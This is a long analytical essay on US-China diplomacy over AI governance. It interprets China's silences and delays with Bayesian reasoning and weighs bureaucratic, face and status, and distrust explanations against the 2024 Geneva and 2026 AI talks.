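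In Young and colleagues' model of silence, a speaker who would like to say something false will lie if there is no penalty for inaccuracy and say nothing if the penalty is high. Silence therefore suggests that the speaker is hiding something only when the penalty for lying is high. In their experiment, 325 people read about a politician who ignored a question on whether a tax reform had worked. They drew stronger conclusions from his silence when he was questioned in a parliament where lying was illegal than when a journalist stopped him in the street. The experiment measured how people interpret silence, not whether they are right, but the model's reasoning also applies to states.

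Suppose an insincere China has a 0.3 probability of staying silent about a pledge that demands little of it, and a sincere China has a 0.6 probability. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so silence lowers a prior 50% probability of insincerity to 33%. The same assumptions imply that an insincere China signs with probability 0.7 and a sincere one with probability 0.4, so a signature raises the probability of insincerity from 50% to 64%. An analyst who took China's silence before Lima as a sign of scruple should therefore have become more suspicious when Xi agreed, and one who became less suspicious did not really believe these probabilities.

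Scholars of international relations have long studied which statements can prove a state's intentions. In 1970, Robert Jervis distinguished signals that a state can easily send whatever it intends from behaviour that is too burdensome, or too closely tied to its real capabilities and aims, to fake. Cheap talk usually means statements that are as easy to make when false as when true. A costly signal is an action that a state with other intentions would be less willing to take.

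Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands, so that they will suffer politically at home if they go back on their word, or sink costs by paying in advance, for example to mobilise troops. His examples mostly concern threats. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that costly signals reassure if trustworthy states will take greater risks than untrustworthy ones to achieve cooperation. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd's model predicts.

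Silence about a proposal that would require major concessions is fairly weak evidence of insincerity, while acceptance would be strong evidence of sincerity. Suppose the United States proposed that each country inspect the other's largest AI training runs. An insincere China would almost certainly not agree, so the probability of its silence might be 0.95. A sincere China would have good reasons to hesitate over foreign inspectors, so the probability might be 0.8. Silence would then raise the estimated probability that China is insincere from 50% to only 54%. Acceptance, with a probability of 0.05 if China is insincere and 0.2 if it is sincere, would lower that estimate to 20%.

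The line between easy pledges and ones that require sacrifice is less clear than this suggests. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) use a formal model to show that a consistently cooperative public line can reassure by itself, even without sacrifices to back it up. If a hostile state has to give up a lot to hide its real policy behind such a line, an insincere China would be slower to sign even an easy pledge. The 0.3 would then rise towards 0.6, and silence would not be evidence for or against insincerity.

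### The objection that the inputs are guesses

All these probabilities are guesses, and a critic can fairly ask what the arithmetic adds. Zlotnick replied that analysts who write "probably" are guessing too, and that their disagreements are just as serious when left implicit. Without the arithmetic, analysts' conclusions can also contradict their own guesses. In University of Michigan experiments that he describes, people judged how well each event in a series fitted war or peace. When their judgements implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically estimated the odds at only 2 to 1.

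The CIA tried the method on a live crisis in September 1969, when a Soviet attack on China seemed possible. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* reports that six analysts began with estimates of the chance of an attack ranging from 20% to 85% and could not clearly explain why they differed. Each then judged how probable every relevant event would have been if war was coming and if it was not. These events included things that had not happened, such as a Soviet call-up of reservists.

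According to CNA, a US research organisation, China had not responded to Moscow's early proposals for talks. But that month the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, came to Beijing. One analyst treated his visit as irrelevant and another saw it as a powerful sign that there would be no war, so they could now see what they disagreed about. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability of war was lower than their intuitive estimate, and no war came. One crisis is not enough to show that the method forecasts better, and Fisk recommends it mainly as an "accounting system" for judgements.

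Applied to the first example, where one silence moved an analyst from 50% to 60%, the accounting looks like this:

- If the analyst had started at 20%, the silence would have moved the estimate to 27%. From 80%, it would have moved to 86%.
- If an insincere China were certain to stay silent, instead of 90% likely, the result would be 62% or 63%.
- If a sincere China would stay silent with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, the result would be 75%. With 0.8, it would be 53%.

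The starting belief affects the final figure most. Zlotnick found the same in his Cuban study, which had few distinct items of evidence to outweigh it. Two people who began at 20% and 80% still disagree almost as much after the silence as before it. Fairfield and Charman suggest that in such cases analysts report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own starting point. They also propose measuring the ratio in decibels and treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. The single silence comes to less than 2 decibels. In the original delay model, two years of silence come to about 9, and reaching 30 would take almost seven years.

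Whether 60% or 88% is enough to justify precautions depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The guess most worth improving in the likelihood ratio is how often, and for how long, a sincere China would stay silent. Analysts can improve it by studying how long Beijing takes to answer proposals that it has no reason to resist.

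## Slow and divided decision-making

The Chinese government could leave an American proposal unanswered for months even if it had no objection, because several bodies have to agree before anyone can accept. If this is the usual cause of a non-response, it makes sense for the United States to wait and ask again. But bureaucratic delay could be used to explain a silence of any length, so the explanation is useful only if analysts have some idea of who has to agree and how long that should take.

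### The route through the Chinese system

The Chinese government does not publish how it handles foreign proposals, so outsiders must infer part of the process. The strongest evidence about who takes part comes from two meetings on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. According to a translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the Chinese statement on the Geneva meeting lists six bodies: the Foreign Ministry, four technology, planning and regulatory agencies, and a party office.

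| Body | Responsibility | Known part in the AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry, department for North America and Oceania | Relations with the United States | Led in Geneva |
| Foreign Ministry, arms control department | Negotiations on global AI governance | Not listed |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy | Attended in Geneva |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning | Attended in Geneva |
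| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industry, including electronics | Attended in Geneva |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Internet regulation, including rules for chatbots | Attended in Geneva |
| Office of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Coordination of foreign policy for the leadership | Attended in Geneva |
| Vice Premier He Lifeng's trade team | Economic talks with the United States | Led in New York |
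| Military | Nuclear forces and military AI | Not listed |

At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, the Foreign Ministry's North America department was responsible for receiving any US proposals on AI, although the arms control department handles global negotiations on AI, as Geopolitechs pointed out soon afterward. Any American who explained the US position on military AI in Geneva was therefore probably not talking to the officials who would prepare China's answer for the Seoul summit that September.

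The ministries then have to be consulted. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reports that a source told Reuters in July 2026 that Chinese authorities would deliberate for another month before deciding which officials from which ministries would attend the coming AI dialogue. That deliberation concerned only the delegation. Judging from their overlapping responsibilities, ministries presumably also comment on the substance of a proposal.

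The party's foreign affairs office probably turns the ministries' views into a recommendation for the leadership. The office was present in Geneva, and Jake Sullivan was to keep discussing nuclear weapons and AI with its director, Wang Yi, after the Woodside summit. The nuclear pledge may well have gone through Wang's office without reaching the Geneva delegation.

Neither government's account of Geneva mentions military officers. But the armed forces answer to the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and the Foreign Ministry cannot give them orders. The commission very likely had a say before Xi made his promise in Lima about nuclear weapons. Decisions finally reach Xi, who has announced or affirmed the important commitments in person. Outsiders do not know how often he settles a disagreement rather than approving what others have already agreed.

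### Fragmented authority and centralisation

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied large energy projects and found that authority below the very top of the Chinese government was fragmented. Ministries of equal rank could not give each other orders, so a project needed a consensus among them, and an agency that disliked it could delay it until someone senior to all of them intervened.

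Suppose six bodies must all clear a proposal, and each has a 30% chance of doing so in any given month. If they work on it at the same time, any one body has an 88% chance of finishing within six months, but the chance that all six finish is only 47%, rising to 92% after a year. If each starts only when the previous one has finished, the average wait is 20 months. These figures are illustrative, and nobody outside the system knows which procedure is closer to the real one. But on either assumption, if a simple proposal has gone unanswered for several years, then probably some body is objecting to it or nobody has circulated it.

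The other feature is centralisation. Xi has moved decisions from the ministries to party commissions, several of which he chairs. In *Overreach* (2022), the political scientist Susan Shirk argues that this concentration of power makes subordinates eager to show loyalty and afraid to give unwelcome advice. An official then has little to gain from recommending an American idea before Xi has shown what he thinks of it. The delay depends much more on when the proposal gets Xi's attention than on how many ministries it concerns.

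If authority is fragmented, we should expect a complicated proposal to take longer than a simple one, and different ministries may give different signals. If authority is centralised, we should expect both kinds of proposal to wait for Xi, after which the answer can come within days.

### The Geneva talks

The Geneva meeting took place six months after Biden and Xi agreed to it at Woodside. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, describes the participants as mid-level officials whose governments expected no tangible outcome.

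Yang Tao, the head of the Foreign Ministry's North America department, chaired the meeting for China. His American co-chairs were Tarun Chhabra, who was responsible for technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

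The readouts agree on the date, the place and the six Chinese bodies, and both call the discussion constructive, but they differ in emphasis. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) gives the subject as "AI risk and safety". It says that the two sides compared their approaches to managing risk, and that the Americans called for safe and trustworthy systems and complained about Chinese misuse of AI. It ends with the need to keep lines of communication open.

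The Chinese readout, which the North America department released on WeChat, gives more space to governance. China wanted the United Nations to play the leading role and was willing to work with others, including the United States, on widely accepted standards. It also protested against American "restrictions and pressure" in AI. The readout ends with both sides recognising that the technology brings opportunities and risks, and recommitting to what their presidents had agreed. Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but considered a calm conversation a success in itself, given how tense relations were.

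Some later accounts of the Geneva meeting differ from the two governments' readouts. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the meeting focused on military applications. This is doubtful, because neither readout mentions military applications and neither government lists a defence official as attending.

### A mismatch, or a bid for chips

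Many American analysts blame the makeup of the Chinese delegation for how little the talks achieved. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted to get export controls lifted. This account combines two explanations, that the two governments sent the wrong people to talk to each other and that Beijing deliberately came to bargain.

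China put a regional department in charge of the AI talks, while the United States chose officials who worked only on technology. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing treated the talks much like earlier climate talks, as a technical discussion that also helped to stabilise the relationship. China's technology ministries attended in a supporting role.

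It is less certain that the Chinese side lacked expertise. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from an American think tank, says that Beijing sent "non-technical representatives from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs". This omits the science, planning, industry and internet agencies that also took part. But the readouts name only one Chinese participant, Yang, and a science ministry can send someone from its international office who has never tested a model, so the list of agencies doesn't show whether the delegation had technical expertise.

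The best evidence for the bargaining reading is the Chinese protest over restrictions and Singer's remark that a "chips for safety" deal was rejected in 2024. Some Americans went further and took the meeting as a sign of bad faith. But a regional department would have raised the main Chinese grievances in almost any meeting with American officials. And the Chinese Commerce Ministry negotiates with Washington on trade, so its absence from the list is odd if the purpose was to win a concession on exports.

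The 2026 New York talks are a partial test. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the session, Stanciuc reported, and China accepted the incident channel six days later. By then, at least, Beijing was willing to agree to a modest safety measure without getting a concession on chips in the same talks. Its attitude could have been different in 2024, but the mismatch reading needs fewer assumptions.

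### Why no second round followed

In May 2024, Geopolitechs expected a second round of talks because both governments had spoken of continuing, although neither government's readout set a date. Neither government has publicly explained why the second round did not happen, and the evidence suggests several possible causes, including some on the American side.

The formal talks lapsed for 24 months. Biden was president for the first eight, when his aides and Wang's were working on the sentence that the presidents affirmed in Lima. Trump was president for the other 16. RSIS had warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks altogether. To count those 16 months as a Chinese non-response, an analyst would first have to show that Washington asked for a meeting and China did not act on the request.

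The gap also fits a structural explanation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution that can test models and also has authority over national security and industrial policy. In the United States, turnover of senior officials with each administration adds to the problem. According to the paper, leaders' endorsement of a dialogue "produces a channel rather than a process" when no such institution supports it.

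By 2026 both governments had moved the AI talks to different offices, and the officials who had met in Geneva no longer ran them. Treasury, under Bessent, led for the United States, and China handled AI in the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry called the New York session the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. The new officials may have had to start much of the preparation again.

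### The delay from May to September 2026

The second gap is shorter and better documented. On 6 May, a week before Trump went to Beijing, Arámburo (2026) reported for Reuters that Bessent was leading the American side of the proposed talks and that Beijing had not yet chosen his counterpart, citing the Wall Street Journal. The presidents agreed on a dialogue, and the Foreign Ministry confirmed this on 19 May when a journalist asked (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

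Bessent had forecast a first session in four to eight weeks, which would have been between mid-June and about 9 July. On 11 July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) noted that the governments had announced few details. Rumours reached Washington that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that this would make the first meeting somewhat political.

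The US and China were in contact in July, but not for the AI dialogue. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reported on 30 July that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had held a video call with He Lifeng to prepare for Xi's visit. On 22 July, AsiaOne had carried the Reuters report that the AI talks would take place in September and that preparations were at an "initial stage". In September, Reuters still described them as the first such talks of Trump's second term, which rules out an official session in July.

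The evidence allows only a rough estimate of how much of the delay was American. The session took place on 20 September, a little over ten weeks after Bessent's outer date. If the source who spoke of another month of Chinese deliberation was right, Beijing was not ready before about 22 August, which accounts for six of those weeks. But in July the American participants were also undecided, and the two sides had not settled an agenda or a location. So even if China was not ready during those six weeks, it may not have caused the delay.

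The remaining four weeks seem to have been a wait for the summit. Reuters's sources had said in July that the talks would probably come just before Xi's visit on 24 September, and that timing suits both sides. The American side was not fully coordinated either. Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reports that two sources told Reuters on 7 September that the talks would be in the middle of the month, while a White House official denied that any meeting on AI was planned for then. Bessent and He met on 20 September.

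American policy was also unsettled on the questions China wanted to raise. Analysts told Reuters that Beijing's priorities included how Washington would control the release of advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its newest models and then partly lifted the restriction. In July, it was still discussing voluntary standards with American companies. Because the government had not yet made a release policy, Bessent could not have said much about it.

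The same source who described the Chinese deliberations said in July that China wanted "real engagement and technical discussions" and not political talks, which complicates the usual story about Geneva. R Street criticised Washington for giving the job to the Treasury, which it considered unqualified to set technical norms for AI safety. Each side now had grounds for the complaint that Americans had made about the Chinese two years earlier.

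### Unanswered calls in three crises

The incident channel will be useful only if someone answers it, and China's record with earlier crisis calls is poor. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that in 1999 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin did not speak until about a week later.

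In April 2001 a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan and made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats tried for hours to reach officials in Beijing before the Foreign Ministry received the ambassador. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister did not take a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

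Supporters of the slowness explanation attribute these silences to a common cause. They argue that calls go unanswered because Chinese officials are not allowed to speak to a foreign government until the leadership has agreed on a position, which it cannot do until it has heard from the military and the ministries. A few hours of silence in 2001 fits this well, since the leadership first had to learn what had happened in the air and relied mainly on its own navy for information.

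But not answering was sometimes a choice. In 2023, the Chinese defence ministry announced five days after the shooting-down that it had declined the call because the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one. Wang Yi met Secretary of State Antony Blinken in Munich nine days later, so Beijing was still willing to talk through another channel. In 1999, Hu Jintao, then vice president, denounced the bombing on national television within two days, while Clinton's call went unanswered. China was able to act quickly enough to have answered that call too.

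Of the three cases, only 2001 is reasonable evidence of slowness, and that delay lasted hours. All three were emergencies in which China saw itself as the injured party, so they are a poor guide to how long it needs to consider a diplomatic proposal. They are more relevant to the incident channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help the two governments clarify facts early in a crisis. Such arrangements would shorten delays caused by confusion but would not prevent a deliberate refusal to answer.

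### Predictions and refutations

If slow decision-making is the main cause of non-responses, China's answers should come late even when a proposal requires it to give up nothing. They should cluster around summits, because a summit forces the ministries to finish deliberating and puts the matter before Xi. Between summits, the Chinese officials Americans meet should be working-level ones who listen, repeat established positions and cannot accept anything. The Geneva talks closely fit this last prediction, and the commitments of 2024 and 2026 fit the one about summits.

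These patterns are not conclusive, because an insincere government would also answer late and send officials without authority. The case for slow decision-making would be stronger if China were equally slow with proposals from governments it trusts, or with ideas that plainly benefit it. If Beijing accepts a comparable offer from Brazil or Singapore within weeks but leaves the American one for a year, the delay is due to who made the offer.

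A quick reply to the United States itself would also be evidence against slow decision-making, and the incident channel seems to be an example. Xinhua confirmed the agreement six days after Bessent proposed it. China may have had longer to consider the idea, because the Americans had already floated information-sharing on AI-linked cyberattacks by 7 September, and Chinese scholars had discussed incident reporting since May. Even so, China accepted a new security channel within a few weeks at most, after needing months to choose a delegation.

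Centralisation explains this better than fragmented authority does. Xi was about to visit Washington and could approve the idea himself. He approved little more than the idea, since the details could wait for the ministries. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. The next round of the dialogue was still to come, and Xiong's version of the Xinhua readout from Shenzhen two days later does not mention it.

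That suggests that Xi generally decides whether to accept a proposal and the ministries decide, much more slowly, how to carry it out. If so, slow decision-making could explain a long wait for staff and procedures, but it is a less likely explanation for a long silence on a simple principle after a summit. For example, setting up the contact points for the incident channel could reasonably take until well into 2027.

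Refusals are harder to blame on slow bureaucracy. China declined to sign the Seoul text on military AI at a summit it attended, and it has had almost four years to endorse the State Department's declaration on the same subject. Officials who needed more time could have asked to discuss the text again, or endorsed it later, as other governments did. China's reason is probably the content of the two documents or who proposed them, rather than slow paperwork.

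## Face, status and the choice of venue

If China turned down the texts on military AI because of who proposed them, concern for face is one possible reason. Accepting a rival's text can look like submission, especially when the rival has asked for an answer in front of other governments.

### Face between people and between governments

In *On Face-Work* (1955), the sociologist Erving Goffman defined face as the positive social value that a person claims in an encounter. The others present can support or destroy that claim. In 1944, the anthropologist Hu Hsien Chin distinguished two Chinese words for face. *Mianzi* is prestige from success and display, and *lian* is the respect a community gives to someone of good character. In diplomacy, "face" usually means something like *mianzi*.

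People will pay to save face. In an experiment that the psychologist Bert Brown published in 1968, teenage boys played a bargaining game against an opponent who exploited them. Some then heard that their audience thought they had looked foolish. These boys gave up more of their own winnings to retaliate than boys whose audience had judged them kindly.

Face matters to a government because its leaders have audiences. The Chinese Communist Party teaches that it ended a century in which foreign powers dictated terms to China, so a leader who visibly yields to Washington gives his critics an argument against him. Other governments are also watching, and if one public demand succeeds, an American administration may make another.

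In a simple model, China accepts a proposal if B − C − F > 0, where B is the benefit to China of the proposal's content, C is what the content requires China to give up, and F is the harm to China from appearing to yield. If B is 5, C is 3 and F is 4, China refuses. If a joint statement with the same wording lowers F to 1, China accepts. Only F depends on who wrote the text, who spoke first and where, so we can detect the effect of face by changing these while keeping the wording the same.

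Status, a state's rank in the eyes of other states, lasts longer than face. Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko argued in *Status Seekers* (2010) that a state dissatisfied with its rank can imitate the leading states, compete with them, or seek distinction in a new area. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization looks like an attempt at the third.

But concern for status can also make Beijing more willing to accept limits. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston argued that China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 even though it constrained China's weapons programme, partly because staying out would have hurt its image as a responsible power.

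### The record of Chinese negotiators

The best-known study of Chinese negotiating behaviour is by Richard Solomon, who took part in talks with Beijing in the 1970s as a White House official. He wrote it for the RAND Corporation. The US government classified it at first because it drew on the official negotiating record. It later appeared as a book, Solomon and Freeman's *Pursuing Interests Through ‘Old Friends’*.

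*Peking's Negotiating Style* (Chang, 1985) summarizes Solomon's finding that Beijing often used a trusted intermediary to convey its position in a "deniable or face-saving manner". Beijing liked to settle general principles first and to negotiate on its own territory. It dragged out the bargaining until it had tested the other side's flexibility, and could then reach agreement very quickly.

Chang also describes cases in which Beijing changed its position substantially without announcing it. China had repeatedly declared that it would not open an office in Washington while Taiwan had an embassy there. When Henry Kissinger visited in February 1973, hoping for something modest like a trade office, Chinese leaders surprised him by agreeing to liaison offices in both capitals.

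When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1978, China refused to rule out using force against Taiwan. The two governments agreed instead that the United States would declare that it expected a peaceful settlement, and that China would acquiesce by not contradicting the statement. American officials counted China's silence as a concession.

Beijing could reject an offer publicly when it wanted to. After Secretary of State Cyrus Vance proposed keeping some American officials in Taiwan in August 1977, Deng Xiaoping openly called Vance's visit a step backwards. Washington had expected a refusal and was trying to gain time.

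Chinese leaders may shift position in private for reasons other than face. A Carnegie Endowment review of James Mann's history *About Face* also says that they have always preferred to negotiate in secret with individuals, but describes them as skilled manipulators of American vanity. Solomon himself thought the intermediaries served to shape the other side's agenda. Secrecy can both protect a leader's standing and give him a bargaining advantage.

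### Predictions and how to check them

If face matters, Chinese officials would probably accept more in private than in public. Analysts can check this once memoirs and archives show what each side had accepted and when. The Lima sentence is consistent with this, since the two governments negotiated it for more than a year while Beijing said nothing publicly, but most governments keep quiet during a negotiation. A better test is whether proposals that Washington publicised took longer than similar ones it kept private. The incident channel is evidence against face by this test, because news of Bessent's proposal was out within a day and China still accepted it that week.

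China would probably also find a jointly written text easier to accept than an American one. The following selection includes texts from several kinds of author.

| Text | Main author or host | China's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that a nuclear war must never be fought, January 2022 | Five nuclear powers jointly | Joined |
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands | Signed |
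| Political Declaration on military AI, February 2023 | United States | Did not endorse |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | United States, in the General Assembly | Co-sponsored |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | South Korea and co-hosts | Declined |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Agreed |
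| Paris summit statement on AI, February 2025 | France | Signed |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Agreed |

Two texts from February 2023 are the closest thing to an experiment on whether face matters. At a summit in The Hague, China signed the Dutch hosts' call to action but did not endorse the declaration that Washington launched there the same week on the same subject. Face could explain the difference, because one text was Dutch and the other American. But the content could also explain it, because the call to action was vaguer and lacked the declaration's nuclear clause.

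The rest of the table only modestly supports the explanation based on face. China co-sponsored a US-drafted resolution, so American authorship does not always prevent Chinese support, at least in the UN. China also declined the Seoul text, which was not American. Both texts it declined contained fairly specific military commitments, and a government that disliked those commitments would have made the same choices even if it had no concern for face.

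If face matters, China should also prefer agreements between leaders of equal rank to joining a list of signatories. Paul Dean's request in 2024 would have made China the fourth government to join a Western pledge, whereas in Lima Xi spoke jointly with the American president. Slow, centralised decision-making would also lead to agreements at summits, so this pattern doesn't show which explanation is right. If China quietly endorsed an existing American text between summits, that would be strong evidence against the explanation based on face.

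### Equal standing and the United Nations

Chinese officials and scholars often talk about equality, and much of what they say is about more than appearances. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong warned against frameworks for risk assessment, technology review and compliance that are "defined unilaterally by the US". Such frameworks determine which models count as dangerous and who has to prove that they are safe. But she was willing to exchange methods for evaluating models and for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, similarly concludes that Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set AI standards.

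China's preferred venue is the United Nations. Two days after China accepted the incident channel, Guo Jiakun called the UN the main channel and described the dialogue with Washington as an "important pathway", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The UN suits a government that cares about rank. China is a permanent member of the Security Council, and a resolution formally comes from the members even if Washington wrote the first draft. Beijing's attachment to the organisation has depended on status. Until it took over China's seat from the government in Taiwan in 1971, it said it would have nothing to do with a UN that admitted both governments.

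China also has practical reasons to prefer the UN. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, and many share China's emphasis on access to AI. UN negotiations are slow and their results are often hard to enforce, which would suit a government that wanted to avoid limits. The preference is therefore poor evidence for any one explanation, and it has not stopped China from making bilateral agreements.

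Chinese scholars disagree about what equal standing requires. Cai warned against a closed club of technological powers and wanted developing countries included. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy institute in Beijing, argued the same week that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would start with the two countries and then take their consensus on nuclear weapons to the other nuclear powers and the UN. If Beijing, which declined the broad Seoul wording in 2024, proposed it at the UN as its own initiative, that would be good evidence that the form had been the obstacle.

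### Two names for one dialogue

The two governments could not agree on a name for the dialogue they set up in September 2026. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The official Chinese list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Each government routinely puts its own country first, but the disagreement over "super intelligence" is unusual.

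Trump dislikes the term "AI", and the White House had said that Xi agreed to his replacement for it. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, when asked about the term, said only that China "respects their choice of the term" and suggested more discussion to seek consensus.

Diplomats have long used "respect" to avoid saying "accept". Chang reports that Beijing concluded 75 joint communiqués on diplomatic relations in the 1970s. Six countries recognised its claim to Taiwan outright, 25 chose weaker verbs such as "take note of", "acknowledge" and "respect", and the other 44 did not mention Taiwan. In 2026 the Chinese spokesperson likewise used a weaker verb in response to Trump's term instead of accepting it.

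China may also have had a substantive objection. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass humans, so the name could seem to exclude the AI already in use. But the disagreement did not prevent the announcement. In November Bessent was still calling the talks a dialogue on "superintelligence", according to The Straits Times. The broadcaster Phoenix Television put the term in quotation marks in its Chinese report, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026). Both governments could accept this, so a dispute over appearances need not block an agreement if each side can publish its own version.

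A smaller difference concerns the word "respect". The Chinese list describes the relationship as one of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", whereas the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had named only "fairness and reciprocity" in May. This difference doesn't support much of a conclusion, because Bessent spoke of a friendship based on mutual respect at a New York dinner in November, according to 凤凰网.

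### Objections to the face explanation

Face can explain almost any outcome after the fact. The Shenzhen summit should have been an ideal setting for a public Chinese commitment, since Xi was hosting an equal. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the presidents holding hands and briefly hugging, but no Chinese text on military AI followed. Someone defending the face explanation could say that Bessent spoiled the chance by announcing the agreement on American television, but could also have credited the warm setting if Beijing had confirmed the agreement.

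If an explanation fits China's silence and its confirmation equally well, neither is evidence for it. Analysts can avoid this problem by writing down their prediction before the next summit. For example, if face was the obstacle, they would expect China to publish a jointly drafted commitment on military AI that no American has announced in advance.

Another objection is that talk of face easily becomes a stereotype. Goffman's theory was about people in general, and Brown's experiment had nothing to do with China. Solomon studied how Chinese officials dealt with Americans, which cannot show that Soviet or French officials behaved differently. American descriptions of Chinese negotiators have also changed too fast for culture to explain the difference. U. Alexis Johnson, who negotiated with Beijing in the 1950s, recalled opponents who ignored written commitments when it suited them, while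 Kissinger found their successors "meticulously reliable", as Chang notes. In the meantime, relations between the two countries had changed much more than Chinese culture had.

The United States also turns down texts it did not write. It refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, which China signed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". It adds that Washington had asked the G20 not to govern AI. Most observers attribute such refusals to American policy, not wounded pride. Chinese refusals deserve the same reading unless specific evidence shows that the form of the proposal was the problem.

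### Appearances or an equal say

A demand for an equal say in the rules can be mistaken for a quarrel about appearances, because both can be disputes over a few words. In the 1950s American and Chinese ambassadors held about forty meetings on a promise not to use force over Taiwan. China was willing to sign a general promise, but not one that mentioned Taiwan, because it believed that would mean accepting two Chinas. A territorial claim depended on the wording, so changing the ceremony would not have helped.

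In the condition above, an unequal say belongs in C, the cost of the content, because it would harm China even if nobody else knew about it. To find out which concern is holding China back, Washington could first offer to change only the form of its proposal, for example by giving it a joint title or announcing it in Beijing. If China then accepts an American draft, it was worried about appearances, but if it holds out until its own experts can help write the rules, it wants an equal say.

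The two governments have yet to define which incidents require a warning through the incident channel, so China's response on this point will soon provide a test of its motives. If China is concerned mainly with face, it could accept an American definition under a joint heading. If it wants an equal say, it would insist on negotiating the thresholds and on American laboratories having the same duty to report as Chinese ones.

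## Doubts about US motives

Even with an equal say in the wording, Chinese leaders might refuse an American proposal because they think it is meant to hold China back. Many Chinese officials and scholars describe US AI policy this way. They have real evidence, but it supports a narrower conclusion than they usually draw.

### The suspicion in Chinese terms

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published days before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, draws on unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts. It reports that some Chinese observers think the United States has historically asked for negotiations and guardrails that constrain others when its lead in a technology was small, and relied on pressure and restrictions when its lead was overwhelming. On this view, an American offer to discuss limits would mainly be a sign that China was catching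 up. Others argue that if Washington were truly worried about AI, it would regulate its own companies first.

American restrictions on China strengthen these suspicions. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote on 3 September that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while it expanded sanctions and export controls. Xiao Qian is the Tsinghua scholar who recommended an incident mechanism in May, so she does not oppose cooperation. She also criticised Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for the dialogue.

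Chinese officials use harsher language. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun made that demand on 24 April, after a journalist asked about American accusations over AI laboratories' intellectual property. The Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere.

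Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, made the same complaint more gently on 30 September, after the incident channel had been agreed. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) quotes him as saying the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes". He also called technological decoupling a "real recipe for risk". For Xie, then, American restrictions are themselves a danger, and a safety agreement that kept them would be incomplete.

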